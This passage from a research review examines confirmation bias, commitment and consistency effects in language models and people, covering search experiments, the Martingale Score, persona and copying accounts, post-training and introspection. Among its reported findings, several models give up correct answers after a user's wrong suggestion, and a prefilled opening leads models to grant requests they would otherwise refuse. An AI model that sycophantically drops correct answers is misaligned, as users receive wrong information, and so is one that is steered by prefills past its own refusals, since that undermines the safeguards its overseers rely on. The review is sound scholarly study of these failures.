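| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 / 0.37 | 38 / 0.50 | 20 / 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11 / 0.25 | 16 / 0.17 | 14 / 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 / 0.35 | 6 / 0.30 | 8 / 0.57 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all the models tended to choose tests that fitted their guess. Without a remedy, GPT-4o solved a game only when its opening guess was correct, so none of its tests led it to a correct rule.

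Models with higher ratios generally solved more games, but written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even as its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The model may have become better at generating plausible rules without trying more often to disprove them. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports a similar correlation across 1,200 rule-discovery games, in which a higher proportion of positive tests strongly predicted failure.

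Jhaveri and colleagues report that the remedies raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match only the models that reasoned first. The other five models averaged 19% success without a remedy, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Keeping track of two rules at once may be too difficult for a model that doesn't reason first. Not every improvement reflects a change in how the model searched. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose 9 points although its ratio hardly changed, and GPT-4o's rose slightly while its ratio fell.

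Training can make the effect last without the instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate tests that Qwen3-32B had chosen under Think-in-Opposites, and Qwen3-8B's success rate almost tripled. They also trained models on tests the models themselves had chosen under Think-in-Opposites, then tried them on a different puzzle, in which a player places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. These models did better than before training, but not as well as untrained models given the instruction.

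The version of Qwen3-8B trained on its own tests also got better at correcting its answers to mathematics problems. With up to five retries, each after a message that its answer was wrong, it solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original model. Training the larger Qwen3-32B brought no statistically significant gain. Since the model was told each time that it was wrong, the improvement may show only that the smaller model had learned to try something different after a failure.

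### Judging evidence that disagrees

People who search for evidence fairly can still misjudge it. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. By their own report, the two groups' beliefs also moved further apart, although everyone had read the same two studies.

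Some of the difference in their ratings could be reasonable. A supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters has reason to suspect an error in a study that finds no effect. But if the two studies are equally good, their results cancel, and she should still be 80% sure after reading both. If she became more certain, she would be using her belief to dismiss one study and then counting the other as new evidence for that belief.

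Later research supports the finding of biased ratings more firmly than that of growing disagreement. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation in people's reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes between people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who start neutral and settle on a moderate view. By that standard, true polarisation after mixed evidence occurred, but infrequently.

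Careful reading can preserve the bias if the reader scrutinises only the arguments they disagree with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on such arguments, looked harder for objections to them and consequently judged them weaker.

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy in 1984. They told some readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which did not help. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite", largely removed the bias.

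Evidence that language models interpret results in this way is mixed. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma gave about the right weight to advice that agreed with it and far too much to advice that disagreed, which is nearly the reverse of confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) reports the human-like pattern in a task where models must revise a conclusion after learning a fact that undercuts it. For example, a model might conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. Updating was biased in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but, in the same turn, still answered that the conclusion followed. Having Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning suppressed the bias. The order of the questions also affected the results, and it explained why one Gemma model had appeared unbiased.

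### When the user suggests a wrong answer

In another part of their experiments with small fictional worlds, Xiao and Yu followed an agent from its first search to its final answer. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, based on first-hand records from the time, correctly name Dagny Vantiel. Three later ones name Maren Corvane. In one version, the user adds that they believe the answer is Maren Corvane but are not sure, and asks the agent to check. The agent can search or open documents up to eight times in total before answering.

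The table shows how a wrong suggestion changed the percentage of runs in which each model answered correctly, had documents with evidence for the right answer in its search results, and opened at least one of those documents. Each model had about 200 pairs of runs.

| Model | Correct answer | Found opposing evidence | Opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
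| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The suggestion had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna included the wrong candidate's name in 14% of its searches without a suggestion and in 79% after the user had mentioned the name. The search tool matches keywords, so a search for "Maren Corvane" tends to return documents about that person. Searching for the name is a positive test, and with this tool it rarely turns up the document that would refute the suggestion. These searches may not reflect any preference for supporting evidence, especially since the user had asked the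 agent to check that name.

Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence among its results but stopped opening it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened it almost as often as before and still made more mistakes. After opening it, MiniMax gave the suggested wrong answer in 45% of runs, but it also gave that answer in 23% of comparable runs without a suggestion, so only about half of those errors can be attributed to the user's suggestion. The figures were 25% and 1% for GLM-5, and 18% and 5% for Haiku 4.5.

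Xiao and Yu then added an instruction to the prompt, either to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table compares each instruction with a baseline in which the agent got the same wrong suggestion but no instruction. It gives the change in percentage points, first in how often the agent opened opposing evidence and then in how often it answered correctly.

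| Model | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 / +40.0 | +21.0 / +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 / +30.0 | +20.0 / +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 / +23.0 | +4.0 / +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 / +30.1 | +0.5 / +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 / −10.5 | +4.0 / −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 / −1.0 | −1.0 / −2.0 |

Telling agents to search for opposing evidence worked well for the models that had not been finding or opening it. GLM-5 also became much more accurate, though it read hardly any more opposing evidence, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read. Some of that gain could have come from picking an answer more often, because GLM-5 had declined to pick one in 22% of runs.

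MiniMax read more opposing evidence and became less accurate. An agent that has already reached the right answer may start to doubt it when told to look for evidence against it, and these worlds always contain three documents that support the doubt. Xiao and Yu did not test this explanation. Their instructions were exploratory, but a developer who adds such an instruction should check the agent's answers, not just whether it consults more sources.

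### The user's guess or the agent's own

A model that follows a user's suggestion may be favouring a hypothesis or deferring to a person. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) does not separate the two, because it defines confirmation bias in models as a tendency to amplify the framing or presuppositions of a user's prompt. Under that definition, sycophancy counts as confirmation bias even if the model has no tendency to favour its own guesses.

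Some deference is also sensible, because users often know something about the question they ask and their guess can be evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. They accept that confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy could each explain their results with users' suggestions.

To test agents without a user's opinion, they asked them to state their own first guess before searching. Accuracy changed by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was detectable. Stating a guess therefore did no detectable harm, unlike hearing a wrong one from the user. But the people and events were fictional, so a model had no basis for guessing "Maren Corvane" and may have offered something vague or easy to abandon. A fairer comparison would test ownership with the same wrong name in every version.

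### Whether reasoning entrenches the first answer

A model may lean towards an answer before it starts to reason, even when no user is involved. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured this in three small open models by recording the probability each gave to every option in a multiple-choice question before it wrote any reasoning. They studied Mistral-7B most closely, using commonsense questions. When the model began with a strong preference, its reasoning was shorter, contained more support for its preferred answer and less criticism of the alternatives, and was more likely to end with that answer.

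They also gave one model another model's reasoning for an answer the first had not preferred. Mistral-7B accepted that answer in 83% of cases when its own preference was weak, but in only 51% when its preference was strong. This resembles confirmation bias, but a reasoner with good grounds for confidence should also be harder to persuade, and the experiment doesn't establish how much harder.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a test that can detect a problem without knowing the right answers. It relies on a property of Bayesian reasoning: before seeing the evidence, a reasoner should expect its confidence to stay the same on average. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of a diagnosis and is about to run a test that passes 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The chance of a pass is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.65. By Bayes' rule,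 a pass would raise its confidence to about 0.86 and a failure would lower it to 0.40. Its average confidence afterwards is:

0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.40 ≈ 0.70

If the agent could predict that it would end up more confident, it should be more confident already. Across many questions, then, its starting confidence should not predict which way it will move. He and colleagues check this by fitting a line:

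change in confidence = M × starting confidence + a constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If a model ends at 85% on average when it starts at 80%, and at 15% when it starts at 20%, the changes are +0.05 and −0.05, and the slope is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17. The slope is positive because the model's confidence tends to move further in the direction it already leaned.

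They applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model rated the confidence expressed at each stage of the reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.103 means that a model starting at 90% confidence shifts upwards by about 8 percentage points more per step than one starting at 10%.

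Random errors in judging the starting confidence would tend to push the score below zero, so they cannot easily explain these results, but an overly cautious starting statement could. If a model writes "probably" when its answers are accurate enough to justify "almost certainly", its confidence will predictably rise as it reasons, even if it treats every argument fairly. The three negative scores are also puzzling, because they all came from prompts that told the model to keep its initial belief, which should have made entrenchment strongest.

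Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the measure detects a real fault in reasoning, but He and colleagues could not show the same link for decisions about papers. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no added prompt to 0.072. A general request to be fair likewise did not help the readers in Lord and colleagues' study. Both people and models have responded better to instructions that specify which opposite case to consider.

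## Imitation, repetition and reward as sources of the resemblance

A language model could favour its first answer, or continue a fruitless search, for reasons quite different from a person's. Training can produce this behaviour in at least three ways. The first is imitation, in which a model learns from human text that people mostly stand by what they have said, and writes its own part the same way. The second is repetition, in which text already in the context becomes more likely to appear again. The third is reward, in which post-training strengthens habits that can look like commitment, such as finishing a task, keeping an answer coherent or agreeing with the user.

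Suppose the ZooKeeper agent keeps editing the quorum code after its test has failed. On the imitation account, it is doing what an engineer who had announced the same diagnosis would probably do next. On the repetition account, the names of the quorum files appear throughout its context, so they appear in its next command too. On the reward account, training rewarded it for passing tests, and another edit seems the quickest way to pass this one.

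If imitation is responsible, the agent should persist more when the diagnosis appears as its own, and its persistence should vary with the character it is playing. If repetition is responsible, persistence should depend on the exact wording, regardless of who wrote it. If reward is responsible, the behaviour should appear or grow during post-training. These causes can also combine, as in Meincke and colleagues' explanation of why models grant a second request.

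### Continuing in character

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the common assumption that human biases pervade the text models learn from, so models may learn the biases too. They tested only post-trained models, so they can't tell from their results at which stage of training a bias arose.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a more specific account of imitation. A chat assistant begins with a hidden preamble that describes a character, often with some sample dialogue. The model continues the text as that character plausibly would, and each turn of the conversation adds to the description or overwrites part of it. After an assistant has defended a view for ten turns, the text describes a character who holds that view.

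A model can be consistent with its past words without having committed to anything. Shanahan and colleagues' best example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model need not choose one at all. It can answer each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and name an object only when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, which models that reason before replying can now do.

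A model that continues in character can also continue to make mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and had them add one word's number to a running total at every turn. They replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones and varied how many of the totals were wrong. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before replying. Copying old totals can't easily explain the effect of errors, because each turn calls for a new number. It looks more like the models were continuing the record as someone bad at arithmetic would.

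The strongest objection to the role-play account is that Shanahan and colleagues confine it to models before reinforcement learning, whereas the assistants people use have been through a great deal of it. The account can also accommodate opposite results, because a model that keeps its answer and one that drops it could simply be playing different characters. It becomes testable when a researcher specifies the character first, as Barkett and colleagues did with their embattled vice-president, but the result is then about the character rather than the model playing it.

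Marks and colleagues extend the idea to post-training. They argue that a pretrained model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. The same inference can happen within a conversation. If someone prefills the start of a reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model often goes on to grant a request it would otherwise have refused, because an assistant who begins that way would probably help. This would explain much of the foot-in-the-door effect in models without assuming that they feel obligated.

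Some behaviour fits the account badly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to combine a habit of answering "No" to such questions with a knowledgeable character. That may be right, but the account is hard to refute if every unhuman lapse can be explained as a failure to portray a character.

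Marks and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that post-training may create goals that belong to no character. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour need not come from a persona. If so, an agent that persists because training rewarded persistence would be poorly described as playing a persistent engineer. Marks and colleagues expect this to become more likely as developers do more post-training. Their impression is that the persona account predicted behaviour about as well after the large increase in post-training in 2025 as before it, but they report no measurements.

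### Copying from the context

A language model can repeat itself without imitating a character. It contains many components called attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a type called induction heads. When the latest token has occurred before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes whatever followed it more likely. If the context contains the command "open quorum_config" and the model has just written "open", the head raises the probability of "quorum_config". Other heads reduce copying, but a sentence still tends to become more likely each time it appears.

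This matters for agents because the software usually keeps a failed command in the context together with its error message, on the assumption that the agent will learn from the error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested that assumption on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In a simulated office with twelve tools, Gumaan took correct calls and introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. The measure was:

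corrective gain = log(probability of the failed call before the attempt) − log(probability of the same call after the attempt and its error message)

The gain was negative in all six models, meaning that the record of failure made the failed call more likely. It averaged −17.38 nats (the units of natural logarithms), or about −1.03 per token, so each token became about 2.8 times as likely on average. Because any exact string has a minute probability, a comparison among four possible calls shows the size of the effect more clearly. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the software always picked the most probable token, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of those cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, although the failed call became more likely in all six.

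Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded". This kept 83% of the effect, so most of it came from having the call in the context. Even a false report that the call had succeeded made little difference. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not change the probability, and an error message that quoted the call raised it slightly.

Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong worked much better, eliminating 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed did at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text, not from explaining the failure.

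Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks by itself:

| What followed a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stayed | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaced the call | 33% | 16% |
| The call stayed, but the software blocked repeats | 42% | 8% |
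| The software deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% |

Blocking repeats clearly reduced them. The description probably did too, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Neither helped the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model made the same faulty attempt to write a file five times in a row. With repeats blocked, it kept making the faulty call but added parts of the error message to it.

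Deleting the failed attempt gave the worst results because the software always chose the most probable token, so the same context produced the same mistake. With that setting, restarting can help only if the new context differs from the one that led to the failure.

The five identical calls can look like a manager pouring money into a failed division, but in the main measurements Gumaan had written the failed calls, so the models had no decision of their own to defend. Whether the calls had failed also made little difference, whereas in Staw's account failure creates the need for justification. And if commitment to the attempt were the cause, the effect should have survived when the exact words were replaced with "attempt 1 failed", since that still tells the agent it had tried.

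Gumaan did not test calls attributed to another agent, so the study can't rule out an additional effect of ownership. The measured effect also shrank with model size, from 23.9 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 13.9 in the largest, and it may not hold in models hundreds of times bigger. Copying also can't explain everything in larger models. Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed that answer to another model, even though the answer was still there to copy.

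### Before and after post-training

Reward is the hardest source to assess, partly because different rewards have opposing effects. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks favours persisting with a goal, and rewarding it for coherence favours standing by its earlier answers, but rewarding it for agreeing with users often leads it to abandon them.

The natural test is to compare one model before and after post-training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues did this for five families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model gave up a correct answer for the one the cue suggested. One cue was a user's opinion. Another was a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already given the wrong answer, which is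 close to a test of commitment.

Across all the cues, the pretrained Llama model gave up a correct answer 11 times, and its post-trained version did so about 5,950 times. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo also did so less than 5% as many times as their post-trained versions. The fake assistant turn had an especially strong effect on post-trained OLMo, which followed it in about 99% of the cases it would otherwise have got right.

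Two things weaken this apparently strong evidence for post-training. The figures are counts rather than rates, so a pretrained model that answered fewer questions correctly had fewer correct answers to abandon. More importantly, a pretrained model has not learned what the role labels mean. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) treats even the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model as a product of post-training. A fake assistant turn may have had no effect on the pretrained models only because nothing identified it as their own output.

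That paper avoids the problem by stating the opinion without pronouns, and it reaches a milder conclusion about the same Llama model. The attention heads that carry a stated opinion into the answer already did so before post-training, and post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest. The two findings are compatible if the pretrained heads are usually too weak to change the final answer. But this is evidence about sycophancy, and Gupta and colleagues found that following a user's suggestion and following a fake assistant turn correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. These directions were partly opposed in Llama, so post-training may not affect both behaviors in the same way.

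Qwen was the exception in their comparison, since its pretrained version gave up more correct answers than the post-trained one, 5,580 against 3,680. Its developers had used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this was the reason, but the effects of imitation and reward can be hard to separate, because a model may learn an assistant's trained habits from text that assistants have written.

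Other work puts more weight on pretraining. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reported cognitive biases in instruction-tuned models but left open where they came from. To find out, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on both their own and each other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, tuned models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than those with the same instruction data did.

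However, there was almost no commitment bias to explain. On a scale from −1 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.06 for escalation and from −0.07 to 0.04 for confirmation bias. The tuning also consisted of imitating example answers, so it did not test the effect of reward. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison for escalation, the foot-in-the-door effect or opinion change after writing an essay. There is little evidence that reward causes any of them.

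### Recognising the experiment

A fourth possibility applies only to tests. A model may recognise a famous experiment and give the published result or, as o4-mini may have done with Staw's task, the answer the textbook recommends. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tries to detect this by varying the prompt and the content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine work, and the content was either the textbook version or a new version with the same structure.

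In the first test, based on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, a participant judges which line matches another after several people have given the same wrong answer. About a third of human answers follow the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so in 83.3% of cases when the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Some of these replies gave the correct line, followed by a statement that the model was going along with the others. The model followed the group in 39.2% of cases when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models followed the group in close to 0% of cases throughout.

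Adding a sentence that described the model as warm, cooperative and valuing group harmony changed that for the larger Llama model. It then conformed in 46.2% of cases when the experiment was named and used its original lines, but in only 3.8% with the invented symbols. This difference would be expected if the model was drawing on what it had learned about Asch's experiment.

Recall of a published number does not explain all of the resemblance, though. Bose also tested framing, the tendency to prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was close to zero unless the prompt named it. When the prompt did name it, the effect was larger with invented content (0.79) than with the textbook story (0.62). The model may know the general pattern of such studies and apply it to new material. Bose tested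 only one scenario of each kind, so this difference may not generalise.

The sunk-cost effect did not appear under any condition. Mentioning an earlier investment made a difference of at most about two percentage points, whereas Bose puts the human effect at around 35. But the prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which left little room for a bias to appear.

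Only the conformity test covered more than one model, so most of these results describe gpt-oss-120B and may not describe others. Conformity also means giving in to other people, not to one's own past. The 83.3% has a simpler reading too, since a prompt that calls something a conformity experiment comes close to asking for conformity. An experimenter could separate recognition of the experiment from obedience to the label by giving a task the wrong name, such as calling the line test a study of anchoring, but Bose has not yet done this. The rate for the unnamed textbook version was zero, so if gpt-oss-120B recognised Asch's lines without help, it did not act on that recognition.

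### Tests that would separate the routes

Imitation, repetition and reward predict different changes in a consistency effect when one factor is varied, although no single comparison isolates a cause. Comparing a model before and after post-training requires dialogue written as an ordinary script with named speakers, because pretrained models have not learned the chat role labels.

| Change to the experiment | Imitation | Repetition | Reward | Recognition |
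|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the same earlier words to another agent | Weaker | No change | Weaker if training rewarded keeping to one's own answers, no change if it rewarded finishing tasks | No clear prediction |
| Describe the earlier words instead of quoting them | Little change | Much weaker | Little change | Little change |
| Replace textbook content with invented content | No change | No change | No change | Weaker if the model recalls the original, perhaps not if it knows the general script |
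| Leave the experiment unnamed | No change | No change | No change | Weaker |
| Test the model before and after post-training | Present before, then varies with the assistant's character | Present before | Appears or grows afterwards | Possible before |

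## What changes when there is no lasting self-image

One argument would rule out the comparison between people and models from the start:

1. Consistency pressure in people protects a lasting self-image, a picture of what sort of person one is.
2. A language model has no lasting self-image.
3. So whatever looks like that pressure in a model is something else.

The conclusion follows only if people feel pressure to stay consistent solely because they want to protect a self-image. If they also keep to their choices for reasons unrelated to self-image, models could share those reasons.

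### Whether people need a self-image to be consistent

Only two of the rival explanations of dissonance, Aronson's and Steele's, require a person to have a self-image beforehand. In Bem's explanation, people infer their self-image from what they have done, so a man who notices that he gave money to a stranger concludes that he is generous.

One way to test this is to study people who cannot remember making a choice. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied 12 patients with amnesia who were largely unable to form new memories, and 12 people of similar age without amnesia. Everyone ranked 15 art prints. After a distracting task, they chose whether they would rather hang the pair they had ranked 4th and 10th at home or the pair they had ranked 6th and 12th. Later they ranked all 15 prints again.

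After choosing, both groups ranked the chosen pair of prints higher and the rejected pair lower. The two shifts added up to 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 among the others. The patients correctly remembered whether they had chosen or rejected a print only 44% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 91% for the other group. Both percentages cover only the prints that people correctly recognised from the choice, and neither group recognised many. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can adjust their preferences to fit a choice without remembering it.

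Even if this finding is correct, it is only indirect evidence about self-image. The amnesia affected new memories, so the patients presumably still had the self-image they had formed before it. Lieberman and colleagues also accept that preferences may have shifted at the moment of choosing, while the patients were still aware of what they were doing.

The free-choice artefact is a bigger problem. It does not depend on memory, so it would produce the same spread in people with amnesia as in anyone else, which is what Lieberman and colleagues found.

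Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, controlled for the artefact. People rated holiday destinations twice and made their choices either between the two ratings or after both. In 12 patients with a milder memory impairment and in a matched group, choosing before the second rating increased the spread only for choices that people later remembered. Forgotten choices also showed a large spread, but it was no larger than when people chose after both ratings, too late to affect them. The patients recalled 26.8% of their choices, and guessing would give 25%, so many "remembered" choices were probably lucky guesses. But the pattern held when Chammat and colleagues counted only choices that people also felt they remembered.

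If Chammat and colleagues are right, Lieberman's result no longer counts against the argument. But their own result does not support the argument either, because remembering what one did is different from having a self-image to protect. They think their findings fit self-perception theory better than traditional dissonance theory, and an agent's context can supply the record of past actions that self-perception requires.

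Young children and monkeys presumably have simpler self-images than adults. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested 30 four-year-olds with stickers they had rated equally, and six capuchin monkeys with sweets of different colours. After choosing between two stickers, the children preferred a third sticker to the one they had rejected 63.0% of the time. When the experimenter had given them one of the first two instead, they preferred the third to the one they had not been given 47.2% of the time. The monkeys' figures were 60.0% and 38.3%. But Chen and Risen showed that, in this design, the artefact alone predicts a figure of two thirds after a choice, which is more than either group reached.

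The same researchers answered this objection with blind choices in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (Egan, Bloom and Santos, 2010). Four-year-olds reached into a stocking that held two toys and took one without looking. They then chose between that stocking, which still held the rejected toy, and another stocking with a third toy. Of the children who had chosen blindly, 66.7% picked the other stocking, compared with 35.4% when the experimenter had decided which toy they took.

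The artefact cannot explain this difference. But Chammat and colleagues object that the second choice was also blind and may have shown how children felt about a stocking rather than a toy. Seven monkeys given only the illusion of choosing showed a smaller difference (60% against 49%), which was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test.

Some consistency effects may depend on a self-image while others do not. Foot-in-the-door worked only on the older children in Eisenberg and Cialdini's experiment, so it might require seeing oneself as consistent, even if preference change after a choice does not. But the first premise has little support as a claim about all consistency pressure. The evidence from patients, children and monkeys is too weak to refute it, but does not rule out theories that don't require a self-image.

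### Four things that could serve as a model's self-image

The second premise depends on what would count as a self-image in a model. There are at least four candidates:

| Candidate | How long it lasts | Who can edit or erase it | Evidence that models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character fixed in the weights by training | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Developers, though a prompt can impose another character for a while | Stable preferences in some models |
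| Record in the context window | Until the session ends or compaction removes it | Anyone who controls the software | Strong |
| Notes stored between sessions | Until someone deletes them | The agent, its developer or anyone else with access to the file | Agents reuse saved conclusions, but may not read them as descriptions of themselves |
| Felt discomfort | Unknown | Unknown | None established |

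Some models have preferences stable enough to suggest a lasting character. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 two-option questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each one in seven wordings. They began with 22 models and kept the eight with at least 327 stable preferences.

Models can be much less stable when they describe themselves. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, de Lima Prestes asked five small open models 21 questions, such as "Do you have intentions?", ten times each. No model stayed coherent across the repetitions. Many of the contradictions arose because a model said it was only a program but also used phrases that made it sound like a person. Current agents run on far stronger models, so the result may not apply to them.

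People remember what they do, and a man who keeps breaking promises may eventually stop thinking of himself as reliable. When an agent breaks a promise, the model's weights do not change, and neither does any character in them. Unless developers use the episode in later training, the only trace is in the context or saved notes.

What the context records strongly influences a model's behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested models on games that involve a secret choice, like twenty questions. When the context contained no choice, the model had none to report later. When the prompt stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the model gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. In another test, the model made a choice itself and the researchers added it to the history. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases, and the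 reasons it gave fitted the choice, whether or not those reasons had caused it.

The context can hold an intention that is not visible in its text, because a model also computes internal activity for every token it reads. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked post-trained models to think of a food, a sport or an invention, and found that the models had largely settled on a topic before writing a word. Such an intention lasts only as long as the session.

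Saved notes last longer but are easy to change. The agent that recorded "solution.py is always read-only" would have started its next session without that belief if someone had deleted the line. A model trained on human writing can describe discomfort whether or not it feels any, so its own reports can't show whether it does.

The premise that language-model agents have no lasting self-image is too simple. Some models have a lasting character and most agents have a record of their actions, but nothing guarantees that the two stay connected.

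### Whether a model disowns words put in its mouth

If a model could tell its own words from inserted ones, it would have at least a basic way to decide which acts it had to be consistent with. Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

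Lindsey then repeated the test, but before the inserted word he added the pattern of internal activity that the model normally has when it is about to discuss bread. The model now often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. As a control, he also added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted word did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check its answer against its earlier internal activity as well as the visible text.

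A less striking possibility is that the added pattern made the sentence itself seem related to bread, so that "bread" became a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so it could read the words, but it may have understood them differently. He also describes these abilities as highly unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an artificially added concept only about 20% of the time.

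Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated that separate test on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model might likewise detect that a sentence in its history is odd without being able to identify what it had intended to write.

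Asvin G. and Lindsey found a subtler sign of recognition in how sure a model is of its next token. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Post-trained models had lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing text by other models. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion parameters and almost absent in models with about 2 billion. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B did not have it.

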